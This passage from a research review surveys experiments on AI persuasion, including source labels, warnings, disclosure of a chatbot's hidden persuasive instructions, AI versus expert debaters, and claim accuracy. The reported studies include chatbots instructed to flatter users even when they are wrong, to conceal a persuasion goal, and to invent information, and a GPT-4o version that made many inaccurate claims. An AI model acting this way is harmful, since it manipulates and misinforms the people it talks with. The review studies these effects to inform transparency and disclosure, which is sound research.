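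The accuracy penalty also depended on how familiar people were with the technology. Based on the reported averages, the label lowered the article's accuracy rating by about 0.08 points among participants who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, compared with 0.24 among those who hadn't. The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the penalty may be different now. Gallegos and colleagues may have found no such penalty because they called their AI an expert. It may also matter that readers tend to assume a human journalist wrote a page resembling BBC News unless told otherwise.

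*AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults*, by Alber, Askay and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 500 people watched a video in favour of ending the sale of flavoured tobacco. In the video, an AI-generated voice told the story of an addiction to vaping. Afterwards, the researchers told participants one of three things about the narrator, or nothing. Only the rating of the speaker changed significantly. The table shows the average ratings on scales from 1 to 5.

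| What participants learned about the narrator | Speaker rating | Message credibility | Perceived effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was an AI | 3.25 | 4.03 | 3.51 |
| It was human | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.75 |
| Nobody knew which | 3.35 | 4.07 | 3.71 |
| Nothing | 3.60 | 4.19 | 3.79 |

The speaker rating is an average of 20 items, 17 of which match McCroskey and Teven's, including all six for goodwill. People may have thought that "cares about me" and the other goodwill items don't apply to software. But for those six items to produce the whole 0.40 gap between the AI and human labels, their ratings would have to fall by an average of 1.33 points, a large drop on a five-point scale. Ratings on some of the competence or trustworthiness items probably fell too. Separate averages for the three dimensions would show whether they did.

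The AI label may also have lowered the other ratings. Message credibility and perceived effectiveness were both lowest under that label. The gap in perceived effectiveness between the AI and human labels was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and groups of 116 and 138 people are too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. Alber and colleagues didn't measure attitudes to the tobacco policy before and after the video, so the study can't show whether the video was also less persuasive when the speaker was rated lower. Participants learned about the narrator only after the video ended, so the label couldn't have affected how they listened.

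In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 Americans advice to a fictional patient and attributed it to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants found the advice more credible when it was attributed to the human nurse. They also found it more credible when it agreed with common sense, which mattered about as much as the source and sometimes more. The counterintuitive advice was accurate too, so the credibility ratings partly measured how familiar the advice sounded. Participants who were more sceptical of medicine, however, rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent.

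### One chatbot, introduced as a person or as a machine

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a persuader's identity matters in conversation, where people might respond to it more strongly than they do on a page. In the experiment, 955 people described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. GPT-4o, introduced as either an AI or an "expert", then argued against it. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. The label made no significant difference, which Boissin and colleagues take as evidence that the facts and arguments are what persuade people.

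However, the label "expert" only implies a human. In their final comments, 45 per cent of participants who saw this label clearly described their partner as a person, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. More participants also dropped out under the expert label (47.5 per cent, against 42.7). The results held when the researchers excluded those who had detected the AI, and when they assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

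*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment with a similar design, found a large difference. Participants debated a Covid-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and about 13 under the human one. The researchers had predicted the opposite, expecting people to see a machine as neutral and feel less need to save face in front of it. Participants rated the AI as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, and as a greater threat to their freedom and face.

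Here a perception and influence changed together, but the size of the difference in influence is uncertain. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of the group with the human label, but removed nobody from the AI group for a similar reason. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may well have been more suspicious and harder to persuade. If none of them had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the average fall under the human label from 13 points to about 9, not far above the 7 points under the AI label.

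Ballot and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Boissin's because health matters more to people personally and because people have become warier of AI. The wording of the labels may also have contributed, since an unnamed expert might have an agenda, while a trainee social worker has no obvious stake in the argument.

The imagined human also matters in the one set of experiments here where an AI label clearly helped. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,061 people read messages that contradicted their views on issues such as vaccination. Everyone within an experiment read the same text, but those who believed it came from an AI thought the source was less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them, and they were more receptive to the message. According to Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*,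 they were also more willing to share the message and look for similar information, and felt less animosity towards the other side.

Tormala attributes this to people expecting a human opponent to be uninformed, biased and trying to win. If so, the AI benefited from comparison with someone readers had already decided not to listen to. Ballot's participants compared the AI with a student or a journalist, and it did badly. The different comparisons may explain why the same label made the source seem less biased in Tormala's project and less neutral in Ballot's.

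People can, however, be receptive to a message, share it or look for more information without changing their opinion on the policy. A supporter of vaccination might listen to the other side, send the message to a friend and remain just as much in favour. Sharing and information-seeking still matter, since they can expose more people to an argument.

### When a label lowers trust

Some labels identify a source as AI and also give details about it, such as its country of origin. Liu and colleagues told 403 Americans either that a chatbot called DiscoveryAI came from an American company or that one called ZhengheAI came from a Chinese company. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against each person's opinion on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Human-like trust, which covers benevolence and integrity, was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the supposedly Chinese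 model. Trust in the model's abilities was practically the same under both labels.

Opinions moved by about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position, and the label made no significant difference to the size of the shift. Liu and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. They could rule out differences in persuasion of more than 0.28 standard deviations. This doesn't show that the label affected persuasion less than trust, because the difference in trust was only 0.26.

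Participants' messages provide better evidence. GPT-5.5 scored each of the 1,209 messages for agreement with the topic statement, without being shown which label the writer had seen. These scores moved towards the chatbot's position at the same rate under both labels, and here the data ruled out a difference of more than 0.20. Only ten messages insulted the AI or its origin, four in the American group and six in the Chinese one.

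Timing is another reason for caution. Participants rated their trust before talking with the AI and gave their final opinions after three rounds of argument, when they also rated the two models about equally objective. Their initial distrust may have worn off as they talked. If so, trust ratings taken at the end might have matched the persuasion result, even though the earlier ratings predicted it poorly.

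Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, measured ratings and influence at the same point. Sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. A banner above the chat carried one of three texts, or there was no banner:

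- a plain label saying that the chatbot was an AI and not human
- a flattery warning: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table gives the effects of the two warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

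| Outcome | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The effects on trust and objectivity are statistically significant, and the effects in the last two rows aren't. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between perception and influence, but a significant result and a non-significant one can be almost the same size. The longer warning lowered performance trust by 0.11 and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, each with a margin of error of roughly 0.1. These estimates are no evidence that the warning affected trust more than influence.

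The study's own rule supports the same conclusion. Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues decided to accept that a warning had no meaningful effect on influence only if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals extend to improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, so neither warning meets the rule. For the intention to repair the relationship, only the longer warning meets it. Averaging the two warnings would not settle whether they affect people's belief that they were in the right, because the estimate would be about −0.085, with an interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.01.

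An effect on trust was also easier to detect than an effect on whether participants thought they were in the right. The trust scores average several ratings of the same chatbot. Participants judged whether they were in the right on a single question, about unrelated disputes, and the researchers had no answer from before the conversation to compare it with. Someone who read a partner's messages and someone who left a friend off a guest list would give very different answers whatever the chatbot said, and that variation makes an effect look smaller in standard deviations. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it can't show what share of the flattery's influence a reduction of 0.09 would represent.

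The warnings lowered trust slightly. It is still unclear whether they also lowered influence slightly, though the longer warning did not make people meaningfully more willing to repair their relationships. Asking people both before and after the conversation how much they were in the right would help show this, because it would remove much of the variation between disputes.

### Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do

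Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested that kind of disclosure the week before the rule took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat, and a banner during it, saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit it, and quoted those instructions.

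Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label. An equivalence test ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Similar tests ruled out all but small effects on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it. These tests are much stronger evidence that the label made little difference than a non-significant result would be. But it made little difference because 98 per cent of the group without a label already knew that they had talked to an AI, so the result can't show what a label would do on social media, where readers often don't know who or what wrote a post.

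The card about the chatbot's intentions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Compared with the AI label alone, it lowered warmth by 5 points out of 100 and raised perceived manipulation by 0.62 on a seven-point scale. People also said they had argued against the chatbot more in their heads. Their messages support this, as 15.5 per cent used a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I disagree", compared with 7.5 per cent under the AI label. They didn't report significantly more anger.

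These reactions fit the theory of persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness that someone is trying to persuade them and by what means. In this theory, people who recognise a persuasion attempt judge it more critically. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured persuasion knowledge with three items, such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy." The average was about 4.6 out of 7 without a label and about 5.2 with the card. People who saw no label were therefore already fairly aware of being persuaded, but their opinions still moved by 12.6 points, so suspecting that a chatbot wants to persuade them apparently protects people less than reading its instructions.

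Part of the rise in persuasion knowledge is unsurprising, since anyone who remembered the card could agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them. The changes in warmth and in participants' messages are more informative. Some participants may also have understated how much their opinions changed to avoid looking gullible after an explicit warning, though their messages suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The card combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Learning that a chatbot was instructed to hide something might put people off even if its goal is harmless.

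*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found a similar effect from a warning about political bias. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

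Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, which is 28 per cent less. Participants given this warning also rated the chatbot as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less, by 0.10. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, they argued back more. They didn't write less or become noticeably more dismissive. Another group read a general warning that AI systems may have biases, which didn't mention a party. The two partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more. A general warning seems to give people less reason to resist than one that specifies which party the AI favours.

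Making a message less persuasive can leave more people with false beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed the model to be truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists. Among people who had strongly believed a misconception, 34 per cent gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22 per cent after the stronger warning. That warning lowered both ratings and influence. Even a trust scale that tracked influence perfectly in this experiment would not measure accuracy.

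### Which ratings change along with influence

The table lists the main label comparisons that include both a rating of the source or message and a measure of influence, ordered roughly by the change in influence.

| Comparison | Ratings | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label or none (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Warmth and perceived manipulation practically unchanged | Practically unchanged |
| AI label, human label or none (Gallegos and colleagues) | No detectable change in perceived accuracy | No detectable change |
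| ChatGPT label or none (Wang and colleagues) | Lower perceived accuracy | No detectable change |
| Chinese or American AI (Liu and colleagues) | Lower human-like trust beforehand | No detectable change |
| Flattery warning or none (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Lower trust and objectivity | Unclear |
| AI or human partner (Ballot and colleagues) | Lower neutrality | Lower, by an uncertain amount |
| Partisan warning or none (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Lower rated persuasiveness and trust | 28 per cent lower |
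| Intentions and AI label, or AI label only (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Lower warmth, higher perceived manipulation | About half |

Perceived manipulation, partisan bias and lack of neutrality changed along with influence. These are beliefs about what the source is trying to do or whose side it is on. They give people a reason to look for flaws in an argument, and in two of the experiments people visibly argued back. Perceived accuracy and trust in the AI's character fell without a detectable loss of influence, though neither study is strong enough to rule one out.

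Changes in general trust are a poor guide to how much a warning reduces persuasion. The partisan warning lowered general trust by about a tenth of a standard deviation and persuasion by 28 per cent. The flattery warnings, tested with different questionnaires and topics, lowered performance trust by about the same amount but may not have changed influence at all.

Resistance to the message could also have shaped how participants saw the chatbot. In the experiments on neutrality, partisan bias and hidden intentions, participants rated the chatbot after it had tried to change their minds. A person who has just resisted an argument may call the speaker manipulative or biased to explain why they weren't persuaded. Random assignment shows that the disclosure changed both the ratings and the persuasion, but it can't show that the perception caused the resistance.

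O'Keefe's point about messages applies to labels too. People who distrust a chatbot may be harder to persuade, but that wouldn't show that labels that lower trust more also lower influence more. The table has too few comparisons, and their topics and scales vary too much, to show whether they do. Researchers could test this by writing twenty or thirty disclosures for the same chatbot, measuring how each affects its influence, and collecting ratings such as trust and perceived manipulation from a separate sample. They could then check which rating puts the disclosures in the same order as their effects on influence. On the present evidence, perceived manipulation seems more likely to do this than trust.

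## Experiments that measure changed minds after talking to a chatbot

Label experiments keep the conversation the same and change what people believe about it. Other experiments vary the persuader or its instructions and measure how much people's opinions change. Few of these were designed to test questionnaires, but several also asked people to rate the chatbot or the author, so they show what such ratings add beyond a direct measure of persuasion.

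### The standard design

A participant rates her agreement with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign her to a conversation in which a chatbot argues for the statement, or to a control conversation about something unrelated. Afterwards she rates the statement again. Because ratings can change even without the chatbot's argument, the researchers measure the effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for their first ratings.

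If both groups start at an average of 40, and the treatment group ends at 51 and the control group at 42, the effect is 9 percentage points. These are points on the scale, not a percentage of people. The conversation may have moved everyone by 9 points, or it may have moved 18 people in 100 by 50 points and had no effect on the rest.

Some researchers report the share of people who support a policy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, counted anyone who expressed any support for a policy as 1 and everyone else as 0. On whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for in-state college tuition, four chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The chatbots therefore won about 20 extra supporters per 100 people, many of whom may have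 moved only from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement. This gain can't be compared with a 20-point shift on a scale. The chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words, while the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so the study compares two campaign formats as much as it compares AI with people.

Reviews combine measures that differ even more. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled twelve comparisons from seven studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. They meant to use the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but two of the twelve comparisons use ratings of perceived effectiveness from the vaccination study by Karinshak and colleagues, even though that study also measured attitudes.

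### More claims, fewer of them accurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

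*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had found that interaction and customisation may add little to a single generic message. This conflicts less than it seems to with the *Levers* study, in which the written message still had about 71 per cent of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and 66 per cent with GPT-4.5. A smaller experiment could easily miss a difference of that size.

Hackenburg's team also gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Telling the models to appeal to people's moral values, or to question them sympathetically as some canvassers do, moved opinions less than the plain instruction. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3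 points more persuasion.

A language model with web search checked 466,769 of those claims and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. Its accuracy scores correlated at .84 with those of professional fact-checkers. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but only 62 per cent were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. If it made 25 claims when told to use facts and 10 otherwise, someone who talked to the more persuasive, fact-using version would have heard about twice as many accurate claims (15 or 16 instead of about 8) and more than four times as many inaccurate ones (9 or 10 instead of about 2).

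The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not shift people's opinions any further. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, persuasion was also unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy may be a by-product of asking a model for more facts than it can reliably supply.

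Persuasiveness is a bad guide to accuracy here. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, so an evaluation based on attitude change would rank the newer version higher. But the newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

Factual instructions don't always make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the same instruction and found almost no difference on average. The instruction slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4 but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. They tested only two issues, compared with hundreds in the *Levers* study, but the result suggests that a model can use facts badly.

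### AI against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on supplying information quickly, AI should have an advantage over even very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text with an AI or a person and did not learn which. The human persuaders included random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

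| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It made them use more facts but did not significantly improve their results.

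The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held its replies to lengths and delays similar to theirs. It normally sent 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. Under the restrictions, its lead was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

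In a separate test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over a control conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation study got another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

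### What people's ratings of the persuader added

After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their partner. Shortening and slowing the AI's replies lowered ratings of its arguments, and of how much people felt they had learned, by about 11.8 points out of 100 each. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by roughly half as much. The restricted AI was less persuasive but seemed 7.5 points more human, so the unrestricted AI's persuasive advantage did not come from seeming more like a person.

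As in the label experiments, participants rated the strength of the arguments after any persuasion had happened, so being persuaded may have raised their ratings. The ratings therefore don't establish that perceived argument strength explains persuasion.

The donation test suggests that this happened. The researchers told Claude to use one strategy, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants then rated their partner on 14 items covering seven strategies. If the ratings could identify a strategy, Claude should have stood out mainly on the two items about a donation's impact. Instead, it beat the canvassers on all 14, and its lead was larger on helping people make a definite plan to give (15.0 points) and on building up from small commitments (12.6) than on the strategy it was told to use (10.3). Claude may have strayed from its instructions, but the researchers suspect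 that the ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

In one rating, similar to the honesty items on credibility scales, participants said how far they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Their answers correlated at only .05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was associated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

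Bai and colleagues asked readers to rate the person they imagined had written a message. In the experiment where the researchers also asked about authorship, 94 per cent of those who read GPT's messages thought a human had written them. Readers rated the imagined writers of GPT's messages as better informed, more logical and less angry than the imagined writers of ordinary people's messages. Ratings of warmth, morality and authenticity did not differ reliably.

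Messages by GPT and by humans changed attitudes about equally, although a researcher who had asked only about knowledge and logic would have expected GPT's to be more persuasive. A statistical analysis of the ratings may explain why. GPT gained an estimated 0.4 points of attitude change from seeming to use more facts and 0.3 from seeming calmer, while human authors gained about 0.7 from seeming more original. These advantages would roughly cancel out.

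This would explain the tie only if the impressions caused the attitude change, and Bai and colleagues warn that this sort of analysis can't show whether they did. An experiment could, by giving readers a calm and an angry version of the same argument.

### Facts, trust and conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, manipulated the possible causes directly. Across two experiments, 2,193 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked with an AI that argued against it. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

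| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original: the AI argues with facts and reasons | 10.9 |
| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI must persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

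Only the last version was clearly weaker than the original. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead of facts. In the second experiment, a single message written for each participant had about 79 per cent of the conversation's effect, which is close to the figures in the *Levers* study.

Short replies did not weaken the effect here, although they had removed the AI's lead over the debaters in Hackenburg's experiment. But Hackenburg's restrictions were much stricter. They cut the words per reply by four fifths and the claims by two thirds, and made people wait, while Costello's short version roughly halved the words and cut the claims by a third. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked may also need only one good answer to the point that convinced him, such as why the flag seemed to wave.

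These experiments could reliably detect only large differences, which for most versions in the table meant at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect. They show that a large effect doesn't require a friendly format or an apparently neutral AI, but either might still contribute a few points.

The conversation tended to change beliefs more among people who already trusted AI. Beforehand, participants rated the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT" from 1 to 7. Costello and colleagues combined data from the second experiment and two earlier ones, covering 2,594 people, and found that each additional point of trust went with a treatment effect about 2.1 points larger. Trust was not essential, since people with fairly low trust still changed their beliefs by 10.7 points more than the control group. The researchers call the role of trust modest. But the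 expected effect is about 6 points larger for someone who answered 6 than for someone who answered 3, which is a lot compared with the average effect of 13 points in the second experiment.

This is better evidence for a trust questionnaire than ratings collected after the conversation, because being persuaded can't have influenced the answer. It still doesn't prove that trust made people persuadable, since those who trust AI may also be more open to changing their minds in general. The finding also compares people, not chatbots, so it can't show that a more trusted chatbot would persuade more.

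Participants in the first experiment also explained their reactions in a sentence or two. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not changed complained of thin evidence, but also of bias and untrustworthiness. The question probably encouraged the first group to talk about content, since it asked what they found persuasive about "the AI's comments". People may also not know why they changed their minds. But their accounts are consistent with the experiment, in which removing the facts removed most of the effect. They also suggest that people more readily think of distrust as a reason to reject an argument than of trust as a reason to accept one.

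### Why announcing the goal may or may not matter

Telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference to conspiracy beliefs. But in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on policy issues, a card disclosing the chatbot's purpose cut its influence by about half.

Chance may explain part of the conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's margin of error allows for a loss of about 35 to 73 per cent of the chatbot's influence. In the study by Costello and colleagues, only 132 people knew the goal in advance, and the range is from a loss of 56 per cent to a gain of 23 per cent. Costello's team calculates that a loss of more than half is very unlikely. But a loss of 40 per cent would be compatible with both experiments.

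The announcements also gave people different information. Costello's participants were told only that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card also described the chatbot's method and its instructions to hide its goal.

The topic is another possible reason. A voter who learns that a campaign wants to win support for its policy can reasonably suspect that the chatbot has left out the other side. Someone defending a conspiracy theory may see less reason to suspect such a motive behind the correction. Specific evidence may also be harder to dismiss than a case for a policy, which depends partly on values. But a warning can make a chatbot less persuasive on factual topics too. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that a chatbot favoured the opposing party, it became worse at correcting economic misconceptions. This suggests that the content of the warning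 matters more than the topic.

Warnings can also push people in opposite directions. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) reports that a warning that threatens someone's existing opinion tends to provoke resistance, while a warning of a very persuasive appeal can make people shift towards it in advance, so that they needn't feel they gave in later. Costello's participants rated their belief before they learned of the AI's goal and again after the conversation, so any such early shift would count as persuasion and could hide some resistance, though nobody has shown that this happened. A single experiment that gave both kinds of announcement to people discussing both kinds of topic would test these explanations much better than comparing two studies with different models and participants.

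### Demand effects and the choice of control

Attitude change measures persuasion more directly than ratings of persuasiveness do, but it is still self-reported. Participants who have spent ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a policy can guess what the researchers are looking for, and some may overstate their agreement to please them. Psychologists call this a demand effect.

Several findings suggest that demand effects are small here. The AI without facts made its position just as obvious as the original did, but reduced conspiracy beliefs by only 3.8 points. This isn't a perfect test, because a few people may feel more obliged to reward a good argument than a bad one. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, some of the AI's effect on opinions also lasted for months, by which time most participants would have stopped caring about pleasing a researcher. Giving away part of a real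 bonus also costs participants more than moving a slider, so they are probably less likely to do it just to be agreeable.

Comparing two persuaders is more reliable than estimating the effect of one, because participants in both groups face much the same pressure. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is therefore more reliable than the estimate that AI moves opinions by 13 or 14 points.

The choice of control also affects the size of the estimate. Hackenburg's control group chatted about a non-political topic, and Costello's talked about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. These controls account for the experience of chatting with an AI and for drift in people's answers, but not for ten minutes spent thinking about the issue, which might change someone's opinion by itself. A control chatbot that asked neutral questions about the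 same policy would separate reflection from persuasion. For conspiracy theories, the weak result when the chatbot didn't use facts suggests that reflection alone does little.

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the control group watched an unrelated video or, because of a technical fault on one issue, saw a blank page. Neither control measures the effect of merely talking to a chatbot. A ranking that combines effects measured against a blank page with effects measured against a chat about cats needs some adjustment for the difference.

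### From attitudes to actions

Campaigns usually want votes, signatures or money, but they measure attitudes because those are easier to collect. O'Keefe doubts that ratings of persuasiveness can identify the better of two messages, but he is much more optimistic about attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compares outcomes within 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour.

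*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found that conversations with chatbots increased the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that got the most people to act. This was true across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and across eight strategies.

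The two findings needn't contradict each other. O'Keefe's studies mostly compared versions of a message that differed in one respect. A chatbot's strategies can differ much more in purpose. One strategy is to explain the issue, and another is to get a person to plan exactly when she will act. Planning could lead more people to sign a petition without making them like it more.

The type of information probably matters too. Facts about an issue did little to get people to act, but facts about what a donation achieves helped Claude raise far more money than the canvassers. Researchers who can't observe behaviour could at least ask about intentions alongside attitudes, as O'Keefe advises. People also have to take part in the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations,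 while weeks of covert persuasion had very little effect.

### Whether people were right to change their minds

A 10-point shift in opinion looks the same in the data whether a chatbot explained a policy well or invented a statistic. This is less of a problem for conspiracy theories, because researchers can usually say which way a belief should move. They can't say which way opinion should move on a policy such as giving every adult $1,000 a month, because the right answer depends partly on values.

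Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, judge the direction of a shift in opinion by comparing it with the shift produced by a deliberative poll, a procedure that many people consider fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss them in small groups and question competing experts. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six chatbots. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade.

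Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. This was true for questions about American politics and for questions about how chatbots should behave, which made up 34 of the 65. The group that talked about travel showed no such pattern, so discussing the proposals must have produced it.

In the polls, Republicans' and Democrats' average opinions moved 0.31 points closer together on an 11-point scale, but after the chatbot conversations the gap was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may agree with its user more than a stranger from the other party would, though they didn't test this.

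Participants also rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the chatbot was. DeepSeek's model did well on all three and GPT-5 did worse on most, but the six models didn't differ reliably in how they changed people's views. This looks like another case where higher ratings didn't go with more influence, but real differences in influence could easily have been missed. The researchers tested influence separately for each of twelve topics, with only about 43 people per model, while the ratings could include everyone who had used a model.

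Agreement with a deliberative poll is evidence that a shift in opinion was reasonable, but it doesn't show that the shift was justified. The poll's organisers choose the experts and write the briefings, which may affect the result, and a chatbot may draw on information that the citizens in 2021 didn't have. The method is also better suited to evaluating chatbots that discuss an issue than those that advocate a position. Campaigns can use chatbots to argue for and against the same proposal, and at most one side can move opinion in the same direction as the poll, even if both argue honestly.

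Comparing averages also doesn't reveal why people changed their minds. If a poll moved towards building new nuclear plants, a voter persuaded by a safety record that a chatbot made up would count as moving in the right direction. Checking the claims in the same conversations, as *Levers* did, would distinguish her from a voter who changed her mind for a good reason.

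## Experiments on whether trust follows accuracy

An average trust score of 6 out of 7 is too high for a chatbot that gets half its answers wrong, but may be about right for one that errs once in a thousand. Researchers therefore can't tell from a trust score alone whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the source's reliability. They also need to know when the source is right, so most experiments on calibration use questions with known answers.

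### Counting right and wrong answers separately

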